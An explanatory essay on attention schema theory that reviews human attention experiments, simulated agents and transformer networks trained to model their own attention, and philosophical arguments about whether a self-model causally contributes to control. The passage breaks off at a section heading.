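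Poor control might also arise because a weak or brief signal from the cue both keeps it out of awareness and gives the brain too little information to direct attention well. Awareness would then precede good control without causing it. The experiments don't rule this out. In two of the Webb experiments, the rings arrived 50 milliseconds sooner when they hid the cue, and in the Wilterson experiments the hidden cue differed in colour from the visible one. The faint-pixel experiment avoids such differences, but Webb and colleagues sorted its trials by what people reported. People may have seen the pixel more easily when their attention happened to be near it already.

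They reply that a weaker signal should draw less attention overall, and the hidden cues did not draw less. Wilterson and colleagues found the same, with a pull towards the cue of 7.4 milliseconds when it was hidden and 7.3 milliseconds when people knew everything about the task. This rules out the simplest version of the objection. But a signal could be strong enough to attract attention for a moment but too brief to support sustained control or learning.

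Another explanation is that people who see the cue decide what to do about it. Webb and colleagues answer that inhibition of return is automatic, and that 50 milliseconds is too short for a decision. The timing argument is weaker than it looks, because the target appeared after 50 milliseconds but people took much longer to respond. A better answer is that people in the Wilterson experiments shifted their attention according to a rule they didn't know existed.

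In all these experiments, researchers change whether people see a stimulus and infer that the schema has changed. To test the control claim directly, they would have to disable the schema and leave the signal from the stimulus intact. They can do that in simulated agents, but not yet in people.

### Would a cerebellum be conscious?

Another objection concerns the claim about awareness. Many neuroscientists think the cerebellum uses a forward model of the body, so if modelling what one controls were enough for consciousness, the cerebellum would be conscious. Yet people aren't aware of the calculations that bring a finger to the nose. An industrial controller with a model of a chemical plant would also be conscious by this standard.

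The objection does not refute the theory as Graziano states it, because the theory is specifically about models of attention. The cerebellum's forward model describes limbs, and the factory's model describes tanks and valves. Neither contains information that would lead a system to claim that it was aware of something.

A harder case would be software that uses a model of its own workload to divide a computer's processing among competing tasks, because that model is closer to an attention schema. Wilterson and colleagues could reply that the software can't report anything, since they require higher cognition to have access to the schema before a person can claim to be conscious. But the rat that Graziano compares his robot to can't report anything either, although it has the same internal models. The theory is therefore clearer about what a claim of awareness requires than about what awareness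 requires.

### Illusionism, global workspace and higher-order theories

Critics also object that the theory explains why people talk about experience but not experience itself. Graziano answered in 2022 that nobody can believe or claim anything unless their brain contains the information behind it. Someone certain that they have experiences must therefore have information describing them as having experiences, and this information could be wrong. He regards "I know I have it because I can feel it" as circular. A critic can accept all of this and still think that the information is there because the experience is real. The experiments on attention can't settle that dispute, since both sides can accept the same results.

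Graziano's position is close to illusionism, the view that experience as people usually conceive of it doesn't exist, and that science should explain why people believe in it. In 2016 he agreed with much of this but disliked the name. In his view, "illusion" wrongly suggests that nothing is there, because attention is real. The word also implies that the brain has made a mistake and raises the question of who is experiencing the illusion. He preferred to call awareness a caricature of attention. By 2019 he and his colleagues were describing the theory as a type of illusionism. They distinguished the information that the brain selects and processes, which they consider real, from the mysterious extra essence that people attribute to themselves.

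Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when attention strengthens it enough to make it available to systems across the brain, such as speech, memory and movement. Graziano and colleagues accept this as an explanation of how the brain selects information, but they think it doesn't explain why people also claim to have an experience. Wilterson and colleagues add that the simplest form of the theory has trouble explaining cases in which people attend more to something they are unaware of. They think the theory could explain these cases with an added mechanism, and they propose the attention schema as that mechanism.

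According to higher-order theories, a person is conscious of something when their brain represents its own processing of that thing as well as the thing itself. In 2016 Graziano distinguished his theory from these because he understood them to require high-level thought. Graziano and colleagues now treat the attention schema as a higher-order representation of the global workspace, which combines higher-order theory with global workspace theory. *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024) goes further and calls attention schema theory a higher-order theory in which the higher-order representation isn't an explicit or deliberate thought. Attention schema theory mainly adds the claim that the schema helps control attention, since higher-order theories in their simplest form make no specific prediction about how well people direct attention to things they don't know they have seen.

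## Artificial agents given a model of their own attention

Several groups have built simulated agents with a model of their own attention that can be switched off, to test whether the model makes attention easier to control. Agents with the model usually do better than agents without it, but adding the model nearly always changes something else too. The agent may get more computing units, or information it would otherwise have to work out for itself. Training may also include a new penalty that pushes the network towards simpler solutions (regularisation). Any of these changes could raise the agent's score even if modelling attention did not help.

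### A clear window in a noisy grid

Wilterson and Graziano trained an agent to catch a falling ball that it could see clearly only through a small, movable window. A game lasts ten time steps. At each step the agent receives two grids of 10 by 10 pixels:

1. The visual grid shows the ball as one black pixel. Every other pixel has a 50 per cent chance of turning black at each step, so the ball is nearly impossible to pick out. The exception is a window of 3 by 3 pixels, the agent's "attention", inside which there is no noise. The bottom row is also free of noise and shows the paddle, which is three pixels wide.
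2. The second grid is the attention schema. It shows a black square of 3 by 3 pixels at the window's current position and is grey everywhere else. It contains nothing about the ball.

The ball starts in a random column of the top row and falls one row per step. It moves diagonally until it is above a randomly chosen end column, then drops straight down, so the first few steps don't reveal where it will land. The window starts on the ball, much as a sudden flash captures a person's attention. After that, the agent has to move the window itself, one pixel per step in any of eight directions. It can also move the paddle one pixel left or right.

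The agent gains half a point for each step on which the ball is inside the window and loses half a point for each step on which it isn't. If the ball is in the window for k of the ten steps, the tracking score is

0.5k − 0.5(10 − k) = k − 5

A perfect tracker scores 5 points. Catching the ball adds 2 points, and missing it subtracts 2. The agent's network had three layers of 200 units and received every frame of the current game so far. Wilterson and Graziano trained five agents for 150,000 games each, starting from different random weights.

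With the schema, the agents reached a tracking score of about 3.5, meaning the ball was in the window for 8.5 steps out of ten. When Wilterson and Graziano blanked the second grid after training, the score fell sharply. That drop is weak evidence by itself, since the agents had learned to rely on a working second grid and had never been trained with a blank one. Wilterson and Graziano therefore also trained agents whose second grid was blank from the start, and these reached only about 0.4, or 5.4 steps out of ten.

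The blank grid still supplied 100 inputs, and the network was the same size, so extra capacity can't explain the difference. When Wilterson and Graziano filled the window with noise but left the schema working, the trained agents scored roughly 0.5. Agents therefore did about as badly without information about the window's location as they did with a window that didn't work.

It is harder to rule out that the schema helped only as extra input. Wilterson and Graziano supplied it to the agents, and it was always exactly right, which makes it more like a sensor than an estimate. The agents did have to learn how the window responds to commands and how its position affects what they can see. Wilterson and Graziano call this the predictive part of the schema and locate it in the network's weights.

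Wilterson and Graziano reply that the second grid added no new information, because a clear patch in a noisy grid already shows where the window is. This is true in principle, but the patch can be hard to identify. Nine noisy pixels contain at most one black pixel about 2 per cent of the time (10 chances in 512), and there are 64 places where a patch of that size could be, so a frame will often contain another patch that looks like the window. An agent could tell them apart by checking earlier frames, since the window moves only one pixel at a time, but a small network would have to learn to do this from rewards alone. The schema made this unnecessary, though Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network, or one with more training, might have managed without it.

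### An agent that could make its own schema

Piefke and colleagues asked whether an agent would learn to track its own attention without being told to. They kept the ball, the noise and the window, but disconnected the square in the second grid from the window. The agent now moved the square with a separate set of actions. It could use the square in any way or ignore it, and no reward depended directly on the square.

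They also removed the stored frames, so the agent had no built-in memory. To make learning easier, they allowed the window and the square only three moves each: straight down, down-left or down-right. The square started each game at the window's position.

The table gives the average scores over 2,000 new games. A perfect tracking score was 4, which corresponds to eight scored steps.

| What happened to the square | Tracking (out of 4) | Catching (out of 2) |
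|---|---|---|
| The agent moved it as it had learned to | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| It copied the window exactly, as in the original study | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| It moved at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Researchers removed it after training | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| It was absent during training too | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent plainly relied on the square. Moving it at random cut tracking from nearly all of the eight steps to about five. Piefke and colleagues consider this a fairer test than removing the square, because the second grid still looks the way it did in training. Without any square, the agents caught the ball about as often as a paddle that never moved, which would cover three of the ten columns and score −0.8. (The agent trained without the square had not finished learning by the time they stopped, so its score may understate what is possible.)

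To find out what the square recorded, Piefke and colleagues trained separate networks to infer the window's location from different inputs. There were 64 possible locations, so random guessing would be right 1.6 per cent of the time. A network that received only the visual grid was right 60 per cent of the time, and adding the square raised this to 81 per cent. The square therefore held information about the agent's attention that the agent could not easily get from the visual grid alone.

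The square alone gave the window's column 60 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for guessing, but more than half of that improvement came from the way Piefke and colleagues had set up the game. A square that moved at random still gave the column 40 per cent of the time, because the square and the window start in the same place and both move down one row per step. After one step, a random square is still in the window's column about one time in three, and it is never more than two columns away. The rise from 40 to 60 per cent came from the agent learning to store information about its attention. Piefke and colleagues had also given the square the window's exact size and shape. They acknowledge these constraints and propose repeating the experiment with a resource that has no structure.

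The learned part was evidently what mattered for control, since tracking collapsed with a random square even though it kept most of the built-in correspondence. It is less certain whether the learned part represented the window or the ball. A successful agent keeps its window on the ball, so a square that recorded the ball's last known position would also show roughly where the window was. Knocking the window off the ball in the middle of a game would separate the two possibilities, because an attention schema should move with the window.

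The square also didn't copy the window exactly. The same position of the square could correspond to several positions of the window, and Piefke and colleagues describe the square's contents as hints. The agent did as well with these hints as with an exact copy, so an attention schema for this task can be quite imprecise. The visual grid presumably supplied the missing information.

Piefke and colleagues then trained one agent at each of five noise levels. Moving the square at random harmed performance most when each pixel had a 50 per cent chance of being black, and much less when there was very little noise or a great deal. When every pixel outside the window is black, the window is visible as a pale patch, so the agent doesn't need to keep a record of it. When there is no noise, the ball is visible everywhere. The square was most useful at roughly the noise levels where the visual grid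 contained the least information about the window, although the match was not exact and each level was tested with only one agent.

In the noisiest grid, the learned square still carried more information about the window than a random one did, but moving it at random barely affected performance. The agent had learned a record of its own attention that it hardly needed. This matters for any attempt to find self-models by decoding, because anyone who only decoded the square would have thought it was an important part of the controller.

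Extra information explains these results better than extra capacity does, and this time the agent had to record the information itself. But the agent had no other memory, so the experiment doesn't show whether it benefited from modelling attention or just from being able to store something. Piefke and colleagues suggest that a larger network, or one with a memory, might infer the window's position without the square.

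### Five ways to wire a schema into an attention mechanism

Most later experiments use the kind of attention found in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer's attention is a calculation that decides how much each part of the input should count. The network turns each part, such as a patch of an image or a token of text, into two lists of numbers, a key and a value. It then compares the keys with another list, the query:

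Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Comparing a query with a key gives a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values using those weights. If one patch gets a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, the first largely determines what the rest of the network receives. This resembles human attention in that selected items have more influence, but it doesn't require moving a window from one place to another.

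Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, combined a mechanism of this kind with a recurrent module, a small network that carries a summary from one time step to the next. They compared five arrangements:

1. Attention works alone, with no recurrent module.
2. The recurrent module processes what the agent sees, and attention selects from the result.
3. Attention selects first, and the recurrent module processes the selection.
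4. Both process what the agent sees, side by side, and both feed the policy.
5. The recurrent module predicts what attention will produce and helps to control it.

The last arrangement is the attention schema. Training penalises the squared difference between the predicted output of attention, h′, and the actual output, h:

loss = (h′ − h)²

The recurrent module also produces a mask, a list of ones and zeros that multiplies the attention scores. Scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with a mask of 1, 0 and 1 become 0.5, 0 and 0.2, so the second patch no longer counts.

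Liu and colleagues tested the arrangements in two cooperative games. In one, several agents with limited views try to avoid seeing moving ghosts, and the team loses a point for each ghost that any agent can see. In the other, two agents clean a maze together as fast as possible. The fifth arrangement did best in both, but Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal.

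Comparing the fifth arrangement with the first is weak evidence about the value of modelling attention, because the first lacks the capacity and memory that a recurrent module adds. The third and fourth are better comparisons because they have the same kind of recurrent module but use it differently. Liu and colleagues also tested versions of the fifth arrangement in which they removed the mask, moved it to the agent's actions, or moved it to the output of attention. In the ghost game, the two best versions were the one with the mask on the attention scores and one that gave the policy the predicted output of attention instead of the real output. The second result suggests that part of the benefit may come from the prediction being a smoother or simpler input, rather than from better control of attention.

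Liu and colleagues did not measure whether any agent represented what its teammates were attending to either, and they list that as future work. The games required cooperation, but an agent would also have helped its team just by controlling its own attention a little better.

### Judging another network's attention

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested the social claim more directly in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*. They adapted the fifth arrangement for images and trained networks to sort pictures into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. For networks with a schema, predicting their own attention made up 5 per cent of the training objective and sorting the pictures made up 95 per cent.

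Each network then served as a sender or a receiver. Farrell and colleagues saved the sender's attention scores for hundreds of pictures and made a shuffled copy of each set. The receiver had to classify each set as genuine or shuffled. They trained only the receiver's last few layers on this new task and froze the rest of its weights. If learning to model its own attention had given a network something useful for interpreting attention in general, the frozen layers should contain it.

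The table shows the percentage of correct judgements, where guessing would give 50.

| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9 | 70.6 |
| Sender without | 54.6 | 52.8 |

Giving the receiver an attention schema helped by about 10 points when the sender also had one, but by less than 2 points when the sender was an ordinary network without one. So the receivers had at most become better at judging networks built like themselves, and had not learned much about attention in general.

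The sender's schema made a much larger difference, of 18 to 26 points. Farrell and colleagues propose that learning to predict its own attention makes a network's attention more regular, and so easier for others to read. The mask may be a simpler explanation. For senders with a schema, the researchers saved the attention scores after the mask had set some of them to zero, while ordinary senders had no mask. Zeros in particular places form a pattern that shuffling destroys, and a receiver might learn to detect that pattern even if the sender had not become more predictable. Testing senders with a mask but no prediction task, and others with the prediction task but no mask, would show which part is responsible.

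Because the schema networks contain extra layers, Farrell and colleagues checked whether they were just more powerful in general. The two kinds of network did not differ significantly in how well they sorted pictures, or in how well they learned to sort a second set of pictures with most of their weights frozen. This counts against extra capacity as the explanation, though Farrell and colleagues note that a null result is weak evidence. It doesn't rule out the mask as the explanation, since the mask could make attention patterns easier to recognise without making pictures easier to sort.

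In their last experiment, two networks coloured in a picture together. On each turn, both chose pixels at the same moment without knowing the other's choice, and both received the same reward:

R = 0.5 · n_new / (1 + 1.7 · n_overlap)

Here n_new is the number of newly coloured pixels and n_overlap the number that both networks chose on that turn. Forty new pixels with no overlap score 20 points, but a single shared pixel reduces that to 7.4, so anticipating the other network helps. Teams in which both networks had a schema averaged 2.04, mixed teams 1.91 and teams without a schema 1.76. Their average overlaps per picture were 54.5, 54.9 and 57.8 pixels, respectively.

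In the mixed teams, where only one network had an attention schema, that network learned to colour just a few pixels per turn, while its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues infer that the partner had learned to predict the schema network, which fits their finding that a schema mainly makes a network easier for others to predict. But the partner could easily avoid overlapping with a network that colours so few pixels, even without predicting it. This explanation fits the teams with two schemas less well, because both networks coloured more pixels later in training while their overlap fell.

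Later writing sometimes overstates this evidence. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues wrote in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* in 2026 that adding an attention schema to artificial networks has consistently improved cooperation. They cite both ball-catching studies in support, but the agents in those studies played alone.

### Networks that predict their own activations

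The idea that self-prediction makes a network more regular comes from Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*. Their networks had no attention mechanism, so there was no attention to model. They recognised handwritten digits, sorted small colour photographs into ten categories, or judged whether film reviews were favourable. Along with its answer, each network had to output a prediction of the activations in one or more of its own layers. Training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

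L = w_c · L_c + (w_s/n) · (â − a)²

L_c is the error on the main task, a is the list of n actual activations, â is the network's prediction of them, and the two w's set how much each part matters.

Training a network to predict its own activations can change the activations as well as the predictions, whereas the target of a prediction task is usually fixed. Suppose a unit's activation is 4 for half of the inputs and 0 for the rest, and the network always predicts 2. The squared error is 4. If training shrinks the activation to 0.4 for the first half and the network always predicts 0.2, the error falls to 0.04. It falls because the activation varies less, even though the prediction still doesn't depend on the input.

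Premakumar and colleagues measured a network's complexity in two ways. The first was the spread of the weights in its last layer, since weights close to zero let a network practically ignore some of its inputs. The second was the real log canonical threshold, an estimate of how many parameters the network effectively uses. Both were lower with self-prediction in all three tasks, and the second generally fell further as self-prediction counted for more in training.

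The networks' accuracy on their main tasks stayed about the same or dropped slightly, apart from a small gain on film reviews. The two smallest digit-recognition networks failed to learn their main task properly when self-prediction was weighted most heavily in training.

Is this a benefit of self-modelling or ordinary regularisation under another name? The team discussed the question with readers under its post *Self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*. The algebra is simple if the predicted layer feeds straight into the output layer. Let W be the weights that turn the activations a into the prediction, and let I be the identity matrix, which copies a list unchanged. The prediction error is then

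‖Wa − a‖² = ‖(W − I)a‖²

The loss can reach zero if the network sets W equal to the identity matrix I and copies the activations, which does nothing to simplify them, or if it shrinks the activations towards zero. One reader pointed out that a network could always predict zero and shrink its activations to match, and that a standard penalty already does this. The team replied that W moved towards I in training without reaching it. They agreed that their loss resembles the standard penalty, with a strength that depends on how far W is from I, and promised to compare the two.

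Another reader suggested that self-prediction uses spare capacity that a network would otherwise use to memorise quirks of its training examples. The failure of the smallest networks fits this, since they had the least capacity to spare. Regularisation is the simplest explanation of the results until somebody compares self-prediction with an ordinary regularisation penalty and with an equally demanding task unrelated to the network itself.

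These self-models shape the network during training but have no effect on what it does afterward, because nothing in the network takes the predicted activations as input. Premakumar and colleagues deleted the prediction outputs before measuring complexity, so that all the networks would have the same structure. Deleting them does not change the classification outputs.

*Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar method without presenting it as self-knowledge. Added nodes learn what activity to expect, and training penalises activity that differs from this. The paper predicts that the network will do worse on unseen examples at first, while it is learning what to expect, and better later because of the regularisation.

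Self-prediction can be useful after training if something uses it. In *SNAP-UQ* (2025), a small network predicts the activations of its own next layer, including how much they should vary. An input that produces surprising activations is probably unlike the training examples, so the size of the surprise can indicate how far to trust the answer. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), a network alters its own components, learns to predict what each alteration does, and uses those predictions to choose later changes to its structure. This is similar to the brain's forward model of the arm, except that the network models its own components instead of a limb.

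### Compressing attention inside a transformer

Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, put a model of attention inside the attention calculation itself. Their module takes the scores from comparing queries with keys, before softmax, and processes them in three stages:

1. An encoder compresses the scores into a short list of numbers.
2. The module replaces that list with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned set of between 64 and 1,024 standard lists.
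3. A decoder rebuilds a full set of scores from the codebook entry.

The transformer adds the rebuilt scores to the original ones, then continues as usual. Training rewards the module for rebuilding the scores accurately and for the network's performance on its task. The codebook is meant to be the schema, a simplified vocabulary for patterns of attention.

The module improved accuracy on all the image-sorting tests that Saxena and colleagues ran, but the size of the gain varied widely. In one test, the network had to switch between two questions about three clusters of dots: whether they formed an equilateral triangle, and whether most of the dots were in the upper half of the picture. Accuracy rose from 78.7 to 96.7 per cent. When the network had to switch between diagnosing eight kinds of eye disease, accuracy rose from 83.44 to 83.46 per cent. These figures slightly overstate the module's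 benefit, because each comes from the best of three ways of telling the module which question to answer. On the eye images, the other two ways gave lower accuracy than having no module.

To rule out extra capacity as the explanation, Saxena and colleagues widened the ordinary image networks to almost the same number of parameters as the networks with the module. This is a better control than most of the other studies have, and it makes the result with the dots impressive. They don't report the same matching for their language tests, in which they added the module to the last layer of DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. The gains were mostly small. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 58.7 to 62.4 per cent, but scores for rating the similarity of two sentences barely changed, by an amount well within chance.

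The module also had mixed results on images that Saxena and colleagues had altered slightly to fool the networks. It helped on all four image sets against an attack that changes the image in many small steps. Against a simpler, one-step attack, the module did worse than the ordinary network on one set at every strength tested, and on two others when the attack was strong.

It is doubtful that the gains come from modelling attention. The module describes current attention scores and doesn't predict where attention will go next. If it reconstructed the scores perfectly, adding them to the originals would double every score. Softmax turns scores of 1 and 0 into weights of 73 and 27 per cent, and doubled scores of 2 and 0 into 88 and 12. A perfect model of attention would therefore only sharpen attention, which the network could already do by using larger queries. Any further benefit must come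 from the module's errors, meaning the detail lost in compression. Discarding detail is a common way to regularise a network, and it may work as well on other activations as on attention scores, but Saxena and colleagues didn't test the same bottleneck elsewhere in the network.

A network that labelled both everyday objects and house numbers used the module's codebook entries differently for the two kinds of image, so the codes carry some information about what the network is doing. Normandale and colleagues propose testing whether a candidate self-model also controls anything by disturbing it and checking whether the network's priorities shift predictably. The codebook would be an easy place to start. A researcher could swap in an entry typical of house numbers while the network processes a photograph of a dog, then check whether its attention moves to where a digit would normally be.

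## What a role in control shows about causal power

Disabling an agent's attention schema usually makes the agent worse at controlling its attention. It is tempting to conclude that the schema, or any other self-model with a job in a controller, has causal power. The argument goes like this:

1. The controller acts on the content of the self-model.
2. Changing that content changes what happens to the plant.
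3. Therefore, the self-model is not epiphenomenal.

The second premise is enough for this conclusion, because if changing the self-model changes the system's behaviour, the self-model has an effect. But that effect might not depend on what the self-model represents, just as the warmth of a dashboard light can melt wax regardless of what the light indicates. The first premise supports the more interesting conclusion that the self-model has its effects because of what it represents. Both premises are harder to establish than they look.

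### Can content have effects?

A controller responds to physical states, such as firing rates or voltages. It would presumably respond in the same way if those states meant something else, or nothing at all. So the states' physical properties seem to cause the response without any contribution from their content.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, argue that a representation's accuracy can be a cause of the success of actions guided by it. They use James Woodward's account of causation, in which X causes Y if, in some circumstances, intervening on X alone would change Y. Suppose someone redraws a bridge in the wrong place on a town map and changes nothing else. The map now matches the town less closely, and fewer people using it reach their destination. The map's accuracy is therefore a cause of their success.

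One example inside the brain is the rat's hippocampus, where patterns of joint activity among cells resemble the layout of the rat's surroundings. In a maze without landmarks, the rat's success at finding food depends on how well these patterns match the layout. More accuracy helps only up to a point, since a very detailed map takes more resources to make and use.

The same reasoning applies to the person whose hand is nudged in the dark. The physical pattern in the body schema explains which command the brain sends, and the mismatch between the schema and the arm explains why the command fails.

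### Changing the content and nothing else

The second premise requires an intervention that affects the plant only through the self-model's content, and ablation often doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose one input to a neural network was always 1 during training, so it carried no information. If the network learned to multiply that input by 3 and add the result to the score for "move left", setting the input to 0 would lower the score by 3. The network might then choose the wrong move, and an experimenter could easily conclude that the input had represented something important.

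When Wilterson and Graziano blanked their ball-catching agent's attention schema after training, they removed both the information about the window's location and nine active inputs. Training with a blank grid from the start avoids confounding the two, and so does moving the square at random, as Piefke and colleagues did.

The opposite mistake is to find information in a state and assume that something uses it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four questions about an internal state: whether it carries information, whether that information is relevant to the agent's goals, whether its format suits the rest of the system, and whether the system uses it. Signals leaving the eye contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them much further before it can easily use that information. A rat looking for food in a maze may have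 a usable record of the walls' texture but no need for it. A state can even be relevant and in the right format without affecting behaviour. The square in Piefke and colleagues' noisiest grid came close to this, since it carried some information about the agent's attention but hardly affected performance.

### Four checks

Four checks would together give strong evidence that a self-model contributes to control because of what it represents:

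1. The representation tracks the agent's state. When the arm or the focus of attention moves, the representation changes to match.
2. The controller uses the representation, so changing it changes the controller's output.
3. A specific error in the representation produces the matching error in behaviour.
4. Researchers can tell the representation apart from the rest of the policy well enough to change it alone.

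*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) summarises a similar test that Harding proposed for language-processing systems in 2023. Under this test, activations represent a property if they correlate with it, the system uses that information in its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. The third check requires not only that misrepresentation be possible but also that a particular error have a particular effect.

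Baker and colleagues give an example of why tracking isn't enough. Someone puts on glasses that flip the image entering their eyes, and at first they reach to the left for an object on their right. Their visual activity still carries as much information about the object's position as before. A researcher could train a decoder to recover the true position from that activity, but the decoder's success wouldn't show that the person was about to reach the wrong way. The direction of the reach shows how the brain is using the activity.

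*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to Harding's criteria, arguing that misrepresentation alone doesn't explain anything and doesn't belong in the definition of a representation. It also argues that tying the definition to one task makes claims about representation less general. The first objection may be right about the definition, but the third check is meant to find out what causes behaviour. The second is a useful warning, since a body model that passes the checks for reaching may play no part in balance.

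A self-model can pass the fourth check without being a separate physical part. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the representations in trained networks generally aren't individual neurons or even sets of neurons. Researchers often have to transform the activations, for instance by rotating them, before they can recognise an algorithm. A direction in a network's activations would pass the fourth check if researchers could shift it without changing anything else.

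Researchers rarely run every check in one study. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) finds the same in brain research, where strong evidence for a representation comes only from combining studies.

### An attention model displaced by two cells

The third check is the most demanding, and it is easiest to explain with numbers. Suppose an agent can move its attention along a row of cells. Let s be the cell where its attention is, ŝ the cell where its self-model places it, and r the target. The error in the model is e = ŝ − s. A simple controller moves attention by r − ŝ, the distance that remains according to the model, so attention ends up at

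s + (r − ŝ) = r − e

If attention is at cell 5 and the target is at cell 7, a controller with an accurate model moves attention two cells to the right. Suppose an experimenter shifts the model two cells to the left, so that it represents attention as being at cell 3. The controller then moves attention four cells to the right, to cell 9, which is two cells past the target. The same shift should cause attention to land two cells to the right of the target wherever the target is, and a shift of three cells should cause a miss of three.

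A real controller may have other evidence about where attention is. If it gives the model a weight of 0.75 and an accurate visual signal a weight of 0.25, the miss should be 1.5 cells. If instead new evidence halves the model's error at each step, successive misses should be 2, 1 and 0.5 cells. Researchers would need to estimate the weights before the test, because otherwise almost any miss to the right could seem to fit the prediction.

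General damage might make attention wander or stop moving, but it would be unlikely to produce this pattern, in which attention shifts by the same distance in the same direction every time.

The direction of the miss also shows what the representation stands for. If it had stood for the target instead of the agent's attention, moving it two cells left would have moved attention two cells left. The same test could settle whether the square in Piefke and colleagues' agent stood for the window or the ball. Moving the square left should shift the window right if the square stands for the window, and left if it stands for the ball.

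### The checks in one robot and one attention agent

The table applies the checks to the four-legged robot that Bongard, Zykov and Lipson built in 2006 and to Wilterson and Graziano's agent. "By design" means the way the researchers built the system guarantees the answer.

| Check | Four-legged robot | Ball-catching agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model tracks the agent's state | Run, by comparing the model with the real body | By design, since the grid always shows the window's true position |
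| The controller uses the model | By design, since the program plans gaits in it | Run, by blanking the grid |
| A specific error produces the matching error | Not run | Not run |
| Researchers can change the model alone | By design | By design for the grid, but not for what the network learned about it |

Researchers could run the third check on the robot by giving one simulated leg the wrong length, predicting how the resulting gait would make the real robot veer, and seeing whether it veers that way. The test of Chen and Tan's simulated arm came closer to this, because giving the arm's self-model less accurate joint axes made every reach less accurate.

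In the ball-catching agent, the schema was either correct or blank, never wrong. Displacing it by two cells would be a poor choice because the window is only three cells wide. The ball would be outside the window, where noise hides it, and the agent would lose track of it. Displacing it by one cell would leave the ball at the edge of the window. The tracking score wouldn't change, since it depends only on whether the ball is inside, so the researchers would have to measure the window's position. They would also need to average over many games, because the agent had no reason to keep the ball exactly in the centre.

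### Control without representation

Some philosophers could accept that an internal state passes these checks and still deny that it represents anything. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe two such arguments about detectors, states that respond to one particular thing. William Ramsey argues that a detector is only a link in a causal chain, and Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that it has no content. Artiga (2026) calls the general complaint trivialisation, meaning that theories of representation are so liberal that too many things count as representations.

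The complaint is partly right about the four checks. If a thermostat's thermometer reads two degrees too low, the thermostat will keep the room two degrees too warm. The thermometer therefore passes the third check, although many people would hesitate to say that it represents the room. The checks can show that a state affects control through its match with what it tracks, but they don't settle whether such a state should be called a representation.

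Gładziejewski and Miłkowski set a higher standard, under which a structural representation has to share the structure of its target and the system has to be able to use it for more than reacting to a stimulus. The robot's self-model seems to qualify, because the program tries out gaits in it before the robot moves. The grid in the ball-catching agent is closer to a detector, since it only registers where the window is. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski are replying to the philosopher Morgan, who argues that structural representations work just like detectors.

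A model that an observer attributes to a system, as Virgo and colleagues do, may fail the fourth check. For example, nobody can change the thermostat's supposed belief without also switching the heater on or off.

### The self-model and conscious experience

A system that has no experiences could still have a self-model that passes all four checks. In *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, Metzinger (2008) uses the four-legged robot to show that a self-model need not be conscious or belong to a living thing. He regards the self-model as a tool for controlling the body as a whole, and as a weapon that evolution kept improving in a "cognitive arms race". In his view, selves don't exist as things, although the experience of being a self does. That experience comes from the part of the self-model that the brain has built into its overall model of the world, while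 other parts work unconsciously.

Metzinger defines a functional state by its causes and effects, so an active self-model, understood as a functional state, has a causal role by definition. Researchers still have to find out whether a particular pattern of brain activity fits the definition. One of his examples is Philip, who had lost his left arm but still felt it and could not move it. When Philip watched his right hand move in a mirror, with its reflection where his left hand would have been, he felt the missing arm move. When he closed his eyes, it felt frozen again. Metzinger concludes that the sight of a moving hand made this part of the self-model available for voluntary control. The case is good evidence about what shapes the model, but it can't show how an error in the model affects movement, because Philip had no left arm that could miss a target.

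Webb and Graziano's argument that awareness isn't epiphenomenal depends on identifying awareness with the content of the attention schema. Wilterson and Graziano apply this identification to their ball-catching agent and suggest that the agent both is and isn't conscious. If the agent's information about attention were put into words, it would describe a third thing, besides the ball and the paddle, that moves around and makes the ball visible when it covers the ball. They think a richer version of this information leads people to believe they are conscious.

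If experience is more than the information in the schema, the extra part might have effects of its own. Displacing the schema can't show whether it does, because that would change both the information and any experience that goes with it at once.

Rosenthal (2008), in *Consciousness and its function*, doubts that being conscious adds much even to human thoughts and desires. A desire for food and a thought about where to find some lead a person to the right place because their contents fit together. The desire and the thought have those contents whether or not the person is conscious of them, so Rosenthal sees little for consciousness to add. He cites a 2006 study by Dijksterhuis and colleagues, in which people made better complex consumer choices when they had not deliberated consciously. Shepherd and Bayne, in *How to think about the functions of consciousness*, call this kind of claim controversial.

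Rosenthal allows that the consciousness of a thought can have effects, so he isn't an epiphenomenalist, but he thinks these effects are too small or too varied to benefit the organism reliably. His argument also leaves out perception, so it doesn't directly contradict Graziano's claim that awareness of something a person sees helps them control their attention to it.

Shepherd and Bayne suggest that, instead of asking what consciousness is for in general, researchers should ask whether it enables, improves or hinders each particular ability. For example, Wilterson and Graziano argue that people's ability to control their attention to a stimulus is severely impaired when they are unaware of it.

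Shepherd and Bayne also distinguish what a part does now from why it exists. Kidneys filter toxins, and that is also why animals have them. Wilterson and Graziano argue that the brain evolved an attention schema because the schema makes attention easier to control. Their agent supports the claim about control, but the schema could have evolved first for another purpose, such as keeping track of what other animals were attending to.

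### When a self-description becomes a cause

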